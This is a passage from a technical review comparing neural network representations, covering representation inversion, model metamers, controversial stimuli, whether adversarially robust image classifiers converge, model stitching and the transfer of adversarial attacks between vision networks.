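|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DenseNet-121 | 53% | 83% | 86% | 1% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 51% | 63% | 79% | 0.3% |
| Robust VGG-16 | 48% | 0.3% | 41% | 1% |
| Standard ResNet-18 | 0% | 0% | 21% | 1% |

The same robust ResNet-18 seems to share most of its invariances with people or almost none, depending on the objective. The researchers recommend the plain objective for comparing networks, because the second makes all of them look too good and the third makes nearly all of them look equally bad. The robust VGG-16 also shows that robust accuracy and human-like invariance do not always occur together.

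The automatic measure is stricter than human judgment. In surveys that used the plain objective, people found the new image closer to the original in 96% of cases for the robust ResNet-18 and 39% for the robust VGG-16, while the automatic measure gave 87% and 4% on the same task. For the standard ResNet-18, both figures were close to zero.

Gradient descent may itself favour unnatural images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search instead. For late layers of standard networks, this search found images that were further from the original than those found by gradient descent, yet other networks recognised them much more often. So when inverting a standard network yields noise, this shows that the network ignores some unnatural changes, but it may also ignore natural ones.

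### Humans as the target

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with people in place of the target network. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot distinguish. A model metamer is an input that differs from an original but produces nearly the same activations at some layer of a network. Feather and colleagues generated model metamers by representation inversion, starting from noise. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than two random images' activations match each other, and if the network assigned the metamer and the original to the same class.

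People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For all ten standard image networks in the first experiments, people recognised metamers from early layers but did little better than chance with those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for two speech networks, whose metamers people had to match to one of 793 words.

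Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Across 26 image networks, recognition of last-layer metamers had a correlation of 0.73 with adversarial robustness. Most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Accuracy on corrupted images and other unusual pictures was practically unrelated to recognition.

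These weak correlations make sense because adversarial examples test whether a network ignores changes that people ignore, while metamers test whether people ignore changes that the network ignores. A network can ignore every change that people ignore, which makes it robust, and also ignore many changes that people notice, which makes its metamers unrecognisable. Feather and colleagues found two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that were equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily than those of the other.

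Passing a test in the metamer direction is also weak evidence by itself. As Feather and colleagues point out, a model that copies its input would pass, because its only metamer is the original. STIR has the same weakness. If the reference network ignores no input changes, the new images equal the originals, and every target network whose representations differ between images scores 1.

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50 were mostly unrecognisable to the other networks, while those from adversarially trained networks transferred better. This agrees with the STIR scores, although Feather and colleagues measured correct classification rather than CKA. The metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Standard networks therefore seem to have many invariances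 that other networks don't share, and adversarial training appears to remove some of them.

If a metamer's peculiarities come from the individual network used to generate it, matching several networks at once should filter them out. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by switching between about four networks during the search. With groups of convolutional networks, even late-layer metamers stayed recognisable to networks outside the group. Groups of standard vision transformers did not have this benefit. Groups of robust transformers produced images that looked natural but that other networks often misclassified, so a natural appearance is not a reliable sign of shared invariance.

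Ono and colleagues examined the direction of transfer on a larger scale, using 80 image networks from 15 families, such as ResNets and vision transformers. They fitted each network to predict people's brain responses to pictures, then generated 9,000 metamers, each of which preserved one family's predictions. On the scale they used to measure changes, the metamers changed the predictions of the family they were made for by 0.09 on average and those of other families by 0.41.

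The change often differed between the two directions. When metamers were tested on models of the same person's brain, about 91% of this asymmetry, measured by squared size, came from general tendencies of single families, and the rest was specific to particular pairs. For example, one family's metamers might work well on all the others, while few metamers from other families work on it. The study did not measure robustness, but it suggests checking whether a reference network gives low STIR scores with every target before attributing a low score to a particular pair. In the comparison of three networks above, the standard network, used as the reference, gave low scores with both of its targets.

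### Controversial stimuli

Instead of accepting any image that the reference represents like the original, one can search for the image on which the target differs most. For this worst case, Nanda and colleagues changed the objective to

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(x')=\|m_1(x')-m_1(x)\|-\|m_2(x')-m_2(x)\| .$$

With these images, STIR was between 0.05 and 0.10 for every pair in the first table, including the two robust networks. Nanda and colleagues judged this version too pessimistic for comparing networks and did not use it further. Adversarial robustness concerns only perturbations up to a set size, but this search can change the image by any amount, so two networks can score near zero even if both are robust to small perturbations.

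The objective also does not guarantee that the reference still represents the two images alike. Suppose the reference outputs *s* and the target outputs 2*s*. Both networks then ignore the same changes, but moving *s* by a distance *d* changes the objective by *d* − 2*d* = −*d*, so the search keeps moving *s* further away. A researcher has to check every result against the tolerance δ before counting it as a difference in invariance.

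Nanda and colleagues used a similar search to check STIR. They measured how far an image had to move before the target's representation changed strongly but the reference's did not, and expected longer distances for pairs with higher STIR. This held for the pair of standard networks and the pair of robust networks. But when one network was standard and the other robust, the distance was longer with the choice of reference that gave the lower STIR. The average distance was 16 to 19 when the target was robust and 7 to 9 when it was standard, whichever network was the reference. The distance therefore seems to measure the target's robustness more than shared invariance.

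Inputs of this kind are known as controversial stimuli, a term from Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*. Their version uses the networks' outputs, so it needs neither CKA nor a choice of layer. To find an image that network *A* classifies as a 7 and network *B* as a 3, they start from noise and raise the score

$$c(x)=\min\{p_A(7),\ 1-p_A(3),\ p_B(3),\ 1-p_B(7)\},$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that *A* assigns to the image containing a 7. The score is high only if both networks are confident and disagree. At least one of them must then be wrong, and people can judge which. This solves a problem that STIR leaves open, since STIR can show that two networks ignore different changes but not which of them is right to do so.

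Golan and colleagues first compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial and 100 ordinary images. When two ordinary classifiers disagreed, the image usually didn't look like any digit, so both were wrong. A generative classifier best predicted people's ratings. It learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that makes the image most probable.

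A second experiment used seven CIFAR-10 classifiers and 60 people. The network that best predicted people's ratings had been trained both to classify images and to model their distribution, and two adversarially trained networks came next. These three did not differ significantly on the controversial images alone. No network in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of the other people did.

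Different networks did best on ordinary images. Standard digit classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the generative one that had ranked first, and a standard VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet did best on CIFAR-10.

The method takes much more computation as the number of classes grows. Nine networks and ten digits give 36 pairs of networks and 90 ordered pairs of digits, or 3,240 searches. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, a single pair of networks would require 999,000 searches. Golan and colleagues suggest searching only a sample of the combinations.

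## Do adversarially robust networks learn the same representations?

In most of the tests with inverted images, robust networks had more similar representations than standard ones, even when their architectures differed. Adversarial training might therefore lead all networks to similar representations. If it does, researchers could learn about other robust networks by studying one, and a close match with a known robust network might be evidence that a new network is robust too.

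### The modified universality hypothesis

According to the universality hypothesis, all networks trained for the same task learn much the same features. The results on standard networks give this strict version little support, since even networks that differ only in their starting weights can ignore different input changes. In *Uncovering Universal Features*, Springer and colleagues (2021) argued for a narrower version, in which the features of slightly robust networks overlap with those of every other network trained on the same data. Their evidence was that adversarial examples computed on slightly robust networks transferred features of the last layer before the output to other networks much better than examples computed on standard networks did.

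Some of the same researchers tested the idea with similarity scores in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*. They compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet, again at the last layer before the output. On validation images, the average CKA between architectures was 0.67. To reduce the effect of features that occur together, they repeated the comparison on images inverted through one of the two networks, starting each inversion from a photograph of a different class. The scores on these images were much lower.

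Adversarial training raised the similarity scores again. Jones reports that as an architecture became more robust, its similarity to every other architecture increased, regardless of how robust the other was. The similarity between a robust and a standard network depended on which of them had produced the inverted images.

Jones and colleagues concluded that robust training strongly limits what different architectures can learn. Under their modified universality hypothesis, robust networks converge on similar representations regardless of architecture, starting weights and other details of training. Jones added that studying a single robust network might therefore reveal something about every other network.

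### How inversion affects the trend

This measure differs from Nanda and colleagues' STIR, although Jones and colleagues describe the two as the same. STIR compares the target network's representations of the original and inverted images, whereas Jones and colleagues compared the two networks' representations of the inverted images. In the cat and dog example, networks A and C both represent species and brightness, so they ignore exactly the same changes, and STIR is 1. But C spreads the pictures more by brightness and A more by species, so Jones and colleagues' measure gives 0.47, the same as CKA on the original pictures.

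Engstrom and colleagues found that inverted images from robust networks look more like the originals, and less like the starting photographs, than those from non-robust networks do. This difference alone can raise the score.

For example, suppose two networks each have one neuron, and the neurons have a correlation of ρ on ordinary photographs. We invert images through the first network, so it represents each inverted image like the original. The second network responds with a weighted average, in which its response to the original has weight *a* and its response to the starting photograph has weight 1 − *a*. If the starting photographs are unrelated to the originals, CKA on the inverted images is

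$$\text{CKA}=\rho^2\,\frac{a^2}{a^2+(1-a)^2}.$$

With ρ = 0.9, CKA on ordinary photographs is 0.81. On the inverted images, it rises from 0.01 at *a* = 0.1 to 0.41 at *a* = 0.5 and 0.80 at *a* = 0.9, although the two networks' representations of ordinary photographs become no more similar.

The same effect could produce the asymmetry. A standard network also represents images inverted through a robust network much like the originals, but a robust network may still represent images inverted through a standard network much like the photographs from which the inversion started.

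A rise in similarity scores on inverted images still means that changes which alter a robust network's representation also alter those of other networks, whereas a standard network responds to changes that barely affect other networks. But only scores on ordinary images can show whether robust networks also arrange those images more similarly in their representations.

### The same comparison on three datasets

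Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) repeated the comparison on ordinary and inverted images in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. They used convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, on a subset with 100 of its classes (ImageNet100) and on CIFAR-10. The networks had either standard training or adversarial training with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 3. For CIFAR-10 the largest limit was 1 because the images are small. The researchers compared the last layer before the output, and only between networks trained on the same data with the same perturbation size.

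They also used four measures, in case the earlier result depended on CKA:

- Linear CKA and the Procrustes distance, converted to a similarity, both compare the arrangement of all the images at once.
- Representation topology divergence (RTD) compares the shapes that the two sets of representations form, such as clusters and loops. It also takes all the images into account.
- Jaccard similarity compares each image's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks. If six of the ten are the same, the two lists contain 14 different images in total, and the score for that image is 6/14, or 0.43.

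The table shows whether similarity increased with the perturbation size used in training.

| Training data | Architectures | Largest perturbation | Trend on ordinary images | Trend on inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 7 | 3 | Increase by all four measures | Increase |
| ImageNet100 | 4 | 3 | Significant only for Jaccard | Increase |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 1 | Significant only for Jaccard | Increase |

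The ImageNet result of Jones and colleagues therefore does not depend on CKA, although some other measures gave lower similarity overall. But on ordinary images the result does not hold on the other two datasets, where similarity was high for ImageNet100 and lower for CIFAR-10, with no clear trend in either. This fits the scores of Nanda and colleagues, who found that pairs of robust CIFAR-10 networks were about as similar by CKA as pairs of standard ones.

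The increase on inverted images, by contrast, appeared on all three datasets. One would expect this combination if inverted images increasingly resemble the originals as robustness rises. The inverted images in the two studies may also differ in quality. Klabunde and colleagues describe changing each starting photograph in three steps, while Jones's published code uses 2,000 by default.

The results on the smaller datasets are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they may seem. Four architectures give only six pairs at each perturbation size, so a moderate trend on ImageNet100 could easily go undetected. The CIFAR-10 networks varied widely in accuracy on clean images, from 57% to 86% after training with perturbations up to 1. Even with standard training, the two wide ResNets reached only about 83%, compared with 93% for the much smaller ResNet-18. The researchers reused most of the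 training settings from ImageNet, which may not have suited the larger networks. Badly trained networks could differ for reasons unrelated to robustness.

The perturbation size used in training also does not fully determine how robust a network becomes. Of the seven ImageNet networks trained with perturbations up to 1, six had a robust accuracy between 56% and 67%, but a DenseNet-161 had only 13%.

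### More similar representations, less similar predictions

Nearly identical networks should also make the same predictions, so Klabunde and colleagues measured agreement, the share of images that two networks assign to the same class. On ordinary images, average agreement fell as robustness increased. On ImageNet, the networks' representations became more similar by all four measures while their predictions became less similar.

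Part of the fall in agreement may come from lower accuracy. Adversarial training reduced the ImageNet networks' average accuracy on clean images from 76% to 63%, and networks that make more mistakes have more opportunities to disagree. Two networks that are each right 76% of the time must agree on at least 52% of the images, because both are right on at least that many. At 63% accuracy, this minimum is 26%. Klabunde and colleagues report that agreement rose relative to the range between the lowest and highest possible values. They give this little weight because the minimum is unrealistic. Reaching it would require the networks' correct answers to overlap as little as possible and the networks never to make the same mistake.

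However, the strict form of the hypothesis fails even after accounting for the robust networks' lower accuracy. Their agreement was well below the maximum that their accuracies allow, so they were far from interchangeable.

A similarity score over all images would hide differences confined to the few images on which two networks disagree. To check for such differences, the researchers computed similarity for the ImageNet networks trained with perturbations up to 3, separating images on which two networks agreed from those on which they disagreed. By CKA, Procrustes and RTD, representations were more similar for the images on which the networks *disagreed*. Jaccard similarity was slightly lower for these images, but the difference amounted to less than one of the ten neighbours.

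This result rules out the simple explanation that a low similarity score marks the images on which two robust networks disagree. It doesn't mean that similar representations cause disagreement, because the two groups contain different images and all three global measures depend on how a group of images is spread out.

Two networks can classify images differently even when their representations are identical. Suppose both have the same two neurons in a layer, with activations *p* and *q* that are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. The first network answers "cat" if *p* is positive, and the second if *p* + *q*/2 is positive. Every similarity measure gives a perfect score at this layer, on all images and on any subset of them. Yet the networks disagree on about 15% of images, because the angle between their decision boundaries is about 27°, which is 15% of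 180°.

Networks that perform almost equally well can also have dissimilar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes two CIFAR-10 networks whose last layer before the output had only two neurons. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

### Retraining the last layer

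In the example, the disagreement comes entirely from the last layer, which turns the representation into a class. Klabunde and colleagues tested whether this was also true of their networks. They replaced the last layer of each of the most robust ImageNet networks with a new one trained from scratch on ordinary ImageNet images, leaving the earlier layers unchanged.

The new classifiers were less accurate on clean images and less robust than the old ones. Lower accuracy normally reduces agreement, but these classifiers agreed with one another more than the original robust networks or standard networks did. The only exceptions were pairs involving ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly. Much of the disagreement between robust networks therefore arises in the last layer, and their lower accuracy alone does not explain it.

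The researchers suggest that the original last layers did not have enough time to converge. Raghu and colleagues found that layers near the input settle first during training. If robust networks develop similar representations only late in training, their last layers receive similar inputs only near the end.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The new classifiers, unlike the old ones, were trained on unperturbed images, and this difference in objective could also explain the gain in agreement. Freezing the earlier layers and continuing adversarial training of the original last layer could separate the two explanations. If lack of training time was the problem, agreement should rise without a loss of robustness. Klabunde and colleagues report retraining the last layer only for robust networks, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on robust representations. Retraining the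 last layers of standard networks would help to answer this.

### How much of the hypothesis survives?

The evidence supports the weaker claim that adversarial training makes some parts of networks more alike. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found a similar result by fitting new classifiers to networks' representations. For each pair of classes, the researchers found the direction in each network's representation that best separates the two, then checked whether two networks placed individual images at similar points along their respective directions. The average correlation between robust networks with similar training was 0.69, even though their architectures differed. The networks had not trained on these images, which showed objects on unrelated backgrounds.

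The same study counts against the idea that robust networks converge because they become more like animal vision. The average correlation with recordings from monkey visual cortex was 0.27 for robust networks, slightly below the 0.29 for standard networks. The correlation between two monkeys was 0.57.

Robust networks also share some sensitivities. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) compares the input changes that different networks respond to most strongly. These changes were largely unrelated between standard networks. They overlapped more between robust networks, but only modestly between robust and standard networks.

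In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another and trained the connection on images inverted through the first network. Two robust networks worked together better than any combination that included a standard one, which further supports the hypothesis. This also held for vision transformers, which extends the hypothesis beyond convolutional networks. Like the other results on inverted images, however, the finding partly depends on how closely those images resemble the originals.

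Agreement about nearest neighbours may be the most general form of convergence. Jaccard similarity, which measures this agreement, was the only measure that tracked robustness on ordinary images from all three datasets. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports a similar result for networks of increasing size. Global similarity scores tend to rise with a network's width and depth, and correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence but left the agreement about neighbours. Network size cannot explain the ImageNet trend in the study by Klabunde and colleagues, though, because they compared largely the same architectures at each level of robustness.

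Robust networks still differ considerably on images other than ordinary photographs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) showed this with controversial stimuli in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, and adjusted an image generator's inputs until two of the networks confidently assigned different classes to the same picture. The generator kept the pictures object-like, unlike the unrecognisable images that Golan and colleagues had obtained from pairs of robust networks.

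The researchers produced 1,008 such pictures and asked people to choose between the two classes for each. They then tested 17 other robust networks, not used to create the pictures, on the same choices. On average, two of these networks agreed on 67.2% of the pictures and two people agreed on 81.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers chose these pictures because they divide robust networks, so agreement on ordinary photographs would probably be higher. But the agreement among people shows that most of the pictures were not simply ambiguous.

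Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network's predictions only within a small distance of natural images. It does not directly constrain where the boundaries between classes lie elsewhere, so two networks can both satisfy the training objective and still classify an image differently when it is far from any natural image.

### Does similarity to a robust network show robustness?

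Even if all robust networks had similar representations, a network with similar representations might not be robust. A network that resembles a known robust network is also less likely to be robust when robust networks are rare. Suppose 10 out of 100 networks are robust, and 9 of these 10 have a similarity score with the known network above some threshold. If 9 of the 90 standard networks also score above it, then half of the 18 high-scoring networks are standard.

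Studies also disagree about how well such a comparison separates robust networks from standard ones. On ordinary images, Cianfarani and colleagues found very low CKA between the two groups. Jones, however, reports that increasing a network's robustness makes it more similar to all other networks, including standard ones. The choice of images may explain part of the conflict. In the formula above, suppose that CKA on ordinary photographs is 0.81 between two standard networks but only 0.54 between a robust and a standard one. If *a* is 0.1 when the inverted images come from a standard network and 0.9 when they come from a robust one, CKA on inverted images is 0.01 for the standard pair and 0.53 for the mixed pair. The robust network then seems more similar to a standard network than another standard network does.

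High similarity can also be a disadvantage. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports that attacks transfer more easily between similar vision models. If robust networks do converge, an attack strong enough to fool one may be more likely to fool the others.

The networks with retrained classifiers show most clearly that a matching representation does not guarantee robustness. Each has exactly the same representation as the original robust network at the last layer before the output for every input, including adversarial examples, so any similarity measure would give the pair a perfect score there. Yet the network with the new classifier is less robust.

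## What do tests based on behaviour reveal that the scores miss?

Similarity scores leave out the layers after the representations they compare. Model stitching includes those later layers by joining the first layers of one network to the last layers of another and measuring how well the combined network performs. Another test compares complete networks by checking whether perturbations that fool one also fool the other.

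### How model stitching works

Call the network that supplies the first layers the front network, and the one that supplies the last layers the end network. Stitching then takes four steps:

1. Freeze the weights of both networks and cut both after the same layer *i*.
2. Insert a small trainable map *T* that turns the front network's representation into an input for the end network's remaining layers.
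3. Train only *T*.
4. Compare the performance of the stitched network with that of the two originals.

If $f_{\le i}$ stands for the first *i* layers of the front network and $g_{>i}$ for the end network's layers after *i*, training for accuracy means solving

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,L\big(g_{>i}(T(f_{\le i}(x))),\,y\big).$$

The map is usually affine, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In a convolutional network, it mixes the channels the same way at every position. For a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, the map has about 4,000 weights after the first block and 263,000 after the last. A more powerful map could solve the task by itself, so its success would show little about the two networks.

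Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. They found that a stitched network can come close to the accuracy of the originals, and that early layers are interchangeable even between networks trained on different tasks. In 2021, Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak used stitching to measure similarity, as did Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. Both groups found that networks trained on the same task under different conditions can be joined with little loss of accuracy, which suggested that all successful networks learn functionally similar representations.

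### Joining robust and standard networks

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, asked whether this also holds between robust and standard networks. They used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, stitched them after each of the eight blocks, and repeated each experiment three times. Their two robust networks correctly classified 84.6% and 80.2% of clean images, and 56.7% and 52.1% of images under a strong set of attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. The standard network they used most reached 90.7% on clean images and 0% under attack.

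Stitching worked for every combination of networks at every block when the map was trained for accuracy on clean images. The stitched networks' clean accuracy was between that of the two original networks, or above both when both were robust. Cianfarani and colleagues found very low CKA scores between robust and standard networks, which would suggest worse results from stitching them.

Robust accuracy was a different matter. Balogh and Jelasity therefore also trained the map adversarially, using

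$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,L\big(h_T(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L\big(h_T(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

where $h_T$ is the stitched network and α is the weight given to perturbed images. The table shows where in the network the stitched combination kept some robust accuracy.

| Front network | End network | Map trained for clean accuracy | Map trained adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
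| Robust | Robust | Later blocks only | All blocks |
| Standard | Robust | First few blocks only | First few blocks only |
| Robust | Standard | Last blocks only | Later blocks only |

Joining two standard networks with an adversarially trained map produced no real robustness, wherever they were joined. Training the map on perturbed images alone (α = 1) gave a robust accuracy of about 10% in some combinations, but only because the stitched network put most images into one of the ten classes. With equal weight on clean and perturbed images, joining them near the output recovered clean accuracy, but robust accuracy stayed near zero.

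Balogh and Jelasity found similar patterns with three other architectures and with house numbers, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

### A robust network stitched to itself

The researchers also used the same robust network for both the front and the end, so the map only had to leave the representation unchanged. Training the map for clean accuracy raised that accuracy at almost every block but removed much of the robustness. The results were similar when training started from the identity map.

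For example, suppose the correct class *y* is either +1 or −1. The input consists of two numbers, *s* and *r*, and one layer of the network passes both on unchanged. The number *s* equals *y* on 85% of inputs and −*y* on the rest, while *r* always equals 0.01*y*. The later layers use only the sign of *s*, so the network is right 85% of the time, and an attacker who can change each number by at most 0.02 cannot change any of its answers.

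A map trained for accuracy can replace *s* with *s* + 200*r*, which equals either 3*y* or *y*, so the stitched network is right every time. But the same attacker can change *r* from 0.01*y* to −0.01*y*, which makes the sum −*y* or −3*y* and every answer wrong. The map raises clean accuracy from 85% to 100% and lowers robust accuracy from 85% to 0%, although the front and end networks are identical and any similarity measure would give them a perfect score.

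Two representations can match for one purpose but not for another. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that calling representations similar is meaningful only with respect to a stated purpose, such as accuracy or robust accuracy.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, which becomes CKA once the kernel matrices are centred, can bound the error of a stitched network on new data. But the bound applies to the average error over a fixed distribution of inputs, so it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

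### Why the last layers fit so easily

The last blocks of a standard network can replace those of a robust one, even though the standard network has no robust accuracy of its own. Balogh and Jelasity suggest this is because both kinds of network gather the images of each class into a cluster as they approach the output. If a robust front network keeps a perturbed image in the right cluster, the map carries it to the right place in the end network, but the map cannot bring back an image that a standard front network has already moved into the wrong cluster.

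The researchers tested this explanation by joining a CIFAR-10 network to the last layers of a network trained on house numbers. Both tasks have ten classes, but the pictures have little in common. With the map trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the last few layers did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10.

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, an affine map can almost always send the centres of ten clusters to any ten other points. Such a map can therefore join two well-clustered layers whatever their clusters represent, so successfully joining two networks near the output is weak evidence that they have learned the same things.

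The failures are more informative because they show that robust and standard networks differ most in the middle layers, after the early layers that process simple features and before the classes have separated. The first few layers of a standard network still contain some information that a robust network can use. This agrees with Cianfarani and colleagues' finding that CKA between clean and perturbed images is high in those layers.

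### Does the map create the match?

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) took this objection further. They trained one network to recognise digits regardless of background colour, and another on coloured backgrounds without digits. They then trained the map on pictures in which each digit always had the same colour. The stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone, even though its front layers had learned only about colour.

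Smith and colleagues even replaced the front network with ten random vectors, one per class, with some noise added to each. The stitching map joined these to the digit network without loss of accuracy. They concluded that successful stitching does not show that two networks use the same information.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, had already noticed that stitching can join layers that one would expect to be very different. In later work, Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, looked for the cause. They compared a map trained on the task with one computed by direct matching, which ignores the labels and brings the front network's representation as close as possible to the end network's own:

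$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|T(f_{\le i}(x))-g_{\le j}(x)\big\| .$$

Layers *i* and *j* may differ here. The researchers used ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViTs), all trained on CIFAR-10, to repeat Kornblith and colleagues' test of finding corresponding layers. They also checked whether each method scores a layer as most similar to itself.

| Method | Layer matched to itself, ResNet | Layer matched to itself, ViT | Corresponding layer found, ResNet | Corresponding layer found, ViT |
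|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

The task-trained map started from the direct-matching solution, so training on the task caused its failures. Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise representations that a given layer does not normally produce. In most cases, the detectors distinguished the task-trained map's output from the end network's own representations almost perfectly. The map produced unusual activations that still led the later layers to the right answer. When direct matching gave high accuracy, its representations also looked ordinary.

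CKA is still best at finding corresponding layers, but direct matching is better at detecting damage. Balogh and Jelasity repeated Ding and colleagues' test with deleted components on three datasets and two architectures. Direct matching, judged by the accuracy of the stitched network, had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with the loss of classifier accuracy, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. These tests used accuracy on ordinary images, so they don't show which measure would better detect a loss of robustness.

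A task-trained map can create a match that was not there, which casts doubt on the 2023 study's finding that robust and standard networks are compatible in clean accuracy. This is much less of a problem for the study's failures to reach robust accuracy, because if a map trained specifically for robust accuracy cannot achieve it, then either no affine map can or the training went wrong. Balogh and Jelasity also accept the method as evidence that two networks are *not* functionally similar.

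### Stitching with inverted images

Direct matching still compares the networks only on the images used to fit the map, so Athanasiadis and colleagues fitted the map on images inverted through the front network. The map should make the stitched network respond to each inverted image as the complete end network does. If the end network ignores the same input changes as the front network, it responds to an inverted image much as it does to the original, and the map also works on ordinary images. Otherwise, the inverted images are misleading examples for fitting the map. The researchers then measured how closely the stitched network's class probabilities matched the end network's on test images.

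One test of the method used a front network trained on CIFAR-10 images in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. When this network was joined to a normal CIFAR-10 network in the usual way, the two reached high agreement in the deep layers, even with direct matching. With inverted images, agreement soon fell to chance. The method also largely stopped the map between the networks from using coloured pixels that neither network had seen in training.

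Under ordinary direct matching, robust and standard ResNet-18s appeared compatible on both clean and adversarial images. With inverted images, mismatches appeared even on clean images. Agreement does not measure robust accuracy, though, because a stitched network can agree with a standard end network on a wrong class. Athanasiadis and colleagues also point out that functional similarity has no accepted true value to check such methods against.

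### Similarity measured by attacks

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, used the transfer of attacks between two networks to measure how similar the networks are. They take the images that both networks classify correctly and perturb them twice, once to fool network *A* and once to fool network *B*. Let $q_{A\to B}$ be the share of the perturbations computed on *A* that also fool *B*. Similarity by attack transferability (SAT) is then

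$$\text{SAT}(A,B)=\log\Big(100\times\frac{q_{A\to B}+q_{B\to A}}{2}\Big),$$

with a small minimum that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If attacks on a standard network always succeed, its SAT with an exact copy is log 100, or 4.6.

The researchers computed SAT for all pairs of 69 ImageNet architectures with clean accuracy between 79% and 83%, using 5,000 images. They also compared networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently. The percentages below are the average scores converted back into rates of successful transfer.

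| What differed | ResNet-50 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method, such as image alterations or learning without labels | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average between the 69 architectures was 2.73, or about 15%. Architecture therefore had the largest effect on shared weaknesses, and starting weights had very little effect. Representation inversion, however, showed that networks that differ only in their starting weights can ignore quite different input changes. The two results are compatible because an attack changes an image only slightly, whereas inversion can change it completely.

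SAT directly tests shared vulnerability, but it depends on the networks' robustness as well as their similarity. Five adversarially trained ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 had an average SAT of only 3.15, but this may partly reflect their robustness, since attacks on robust networks often fail even on the network they were computed on. The more robust of Balogh and Jelasity's two networks lost about a third of its correct answers under attack, so its SAT with an exact copy of itself would be only about 3.5. SAT also averages the two directions of transfer, which hides differences like the one Cianfarani and colleagues found between attacks computed on robust and on standard networks.

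### Can CKA predict which attacks transfer?

An attacker who cannot look inside a network may develop an attack on a substitute and hope that it transfers. Measuring transfer requires running attacks, and nobody can test every possible substitute. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, by Disesdi Susanna Cox and Niklas Bunzel, proposes using CKA to help estimate the risk from substitutes that a company has not tested. The paper recommends testing more than two substitutes, including at least one with high CKA to the company's network and at least one with low CKA, and then using a regression to estimate the overall risk.

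The proposal contains no experiments. Its evidence that CKA can help estimate success rates comes from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, in which Klause and Bunzel compared 20 convolutional networks under 14 types of attack. CKA between the networks ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. No attack's success rate correlated consistently with CKA across networks. Some older or smaller networks showed signs of a correlation, but ResNets showed none. Comparing only layers at similar depths widened the range of scores but did not change the conclusion.

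The encouraging result came from a decision tree, a model that makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. Klause and Bunzel gave it the similarity score and the number of layers in each network, trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

| Attacks | Predictions within one percentage point | Squared error, compared with always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (using only a network's outputs), any wrong class | 74% | 95% lower |
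| Black-box, a chosen wrong class | 96% | 99% lower |
| White-box (using a network's internals), any wrong class | 4% | 34% higher |
| White-box, a chosen wrong class | 3% | 15% higher |

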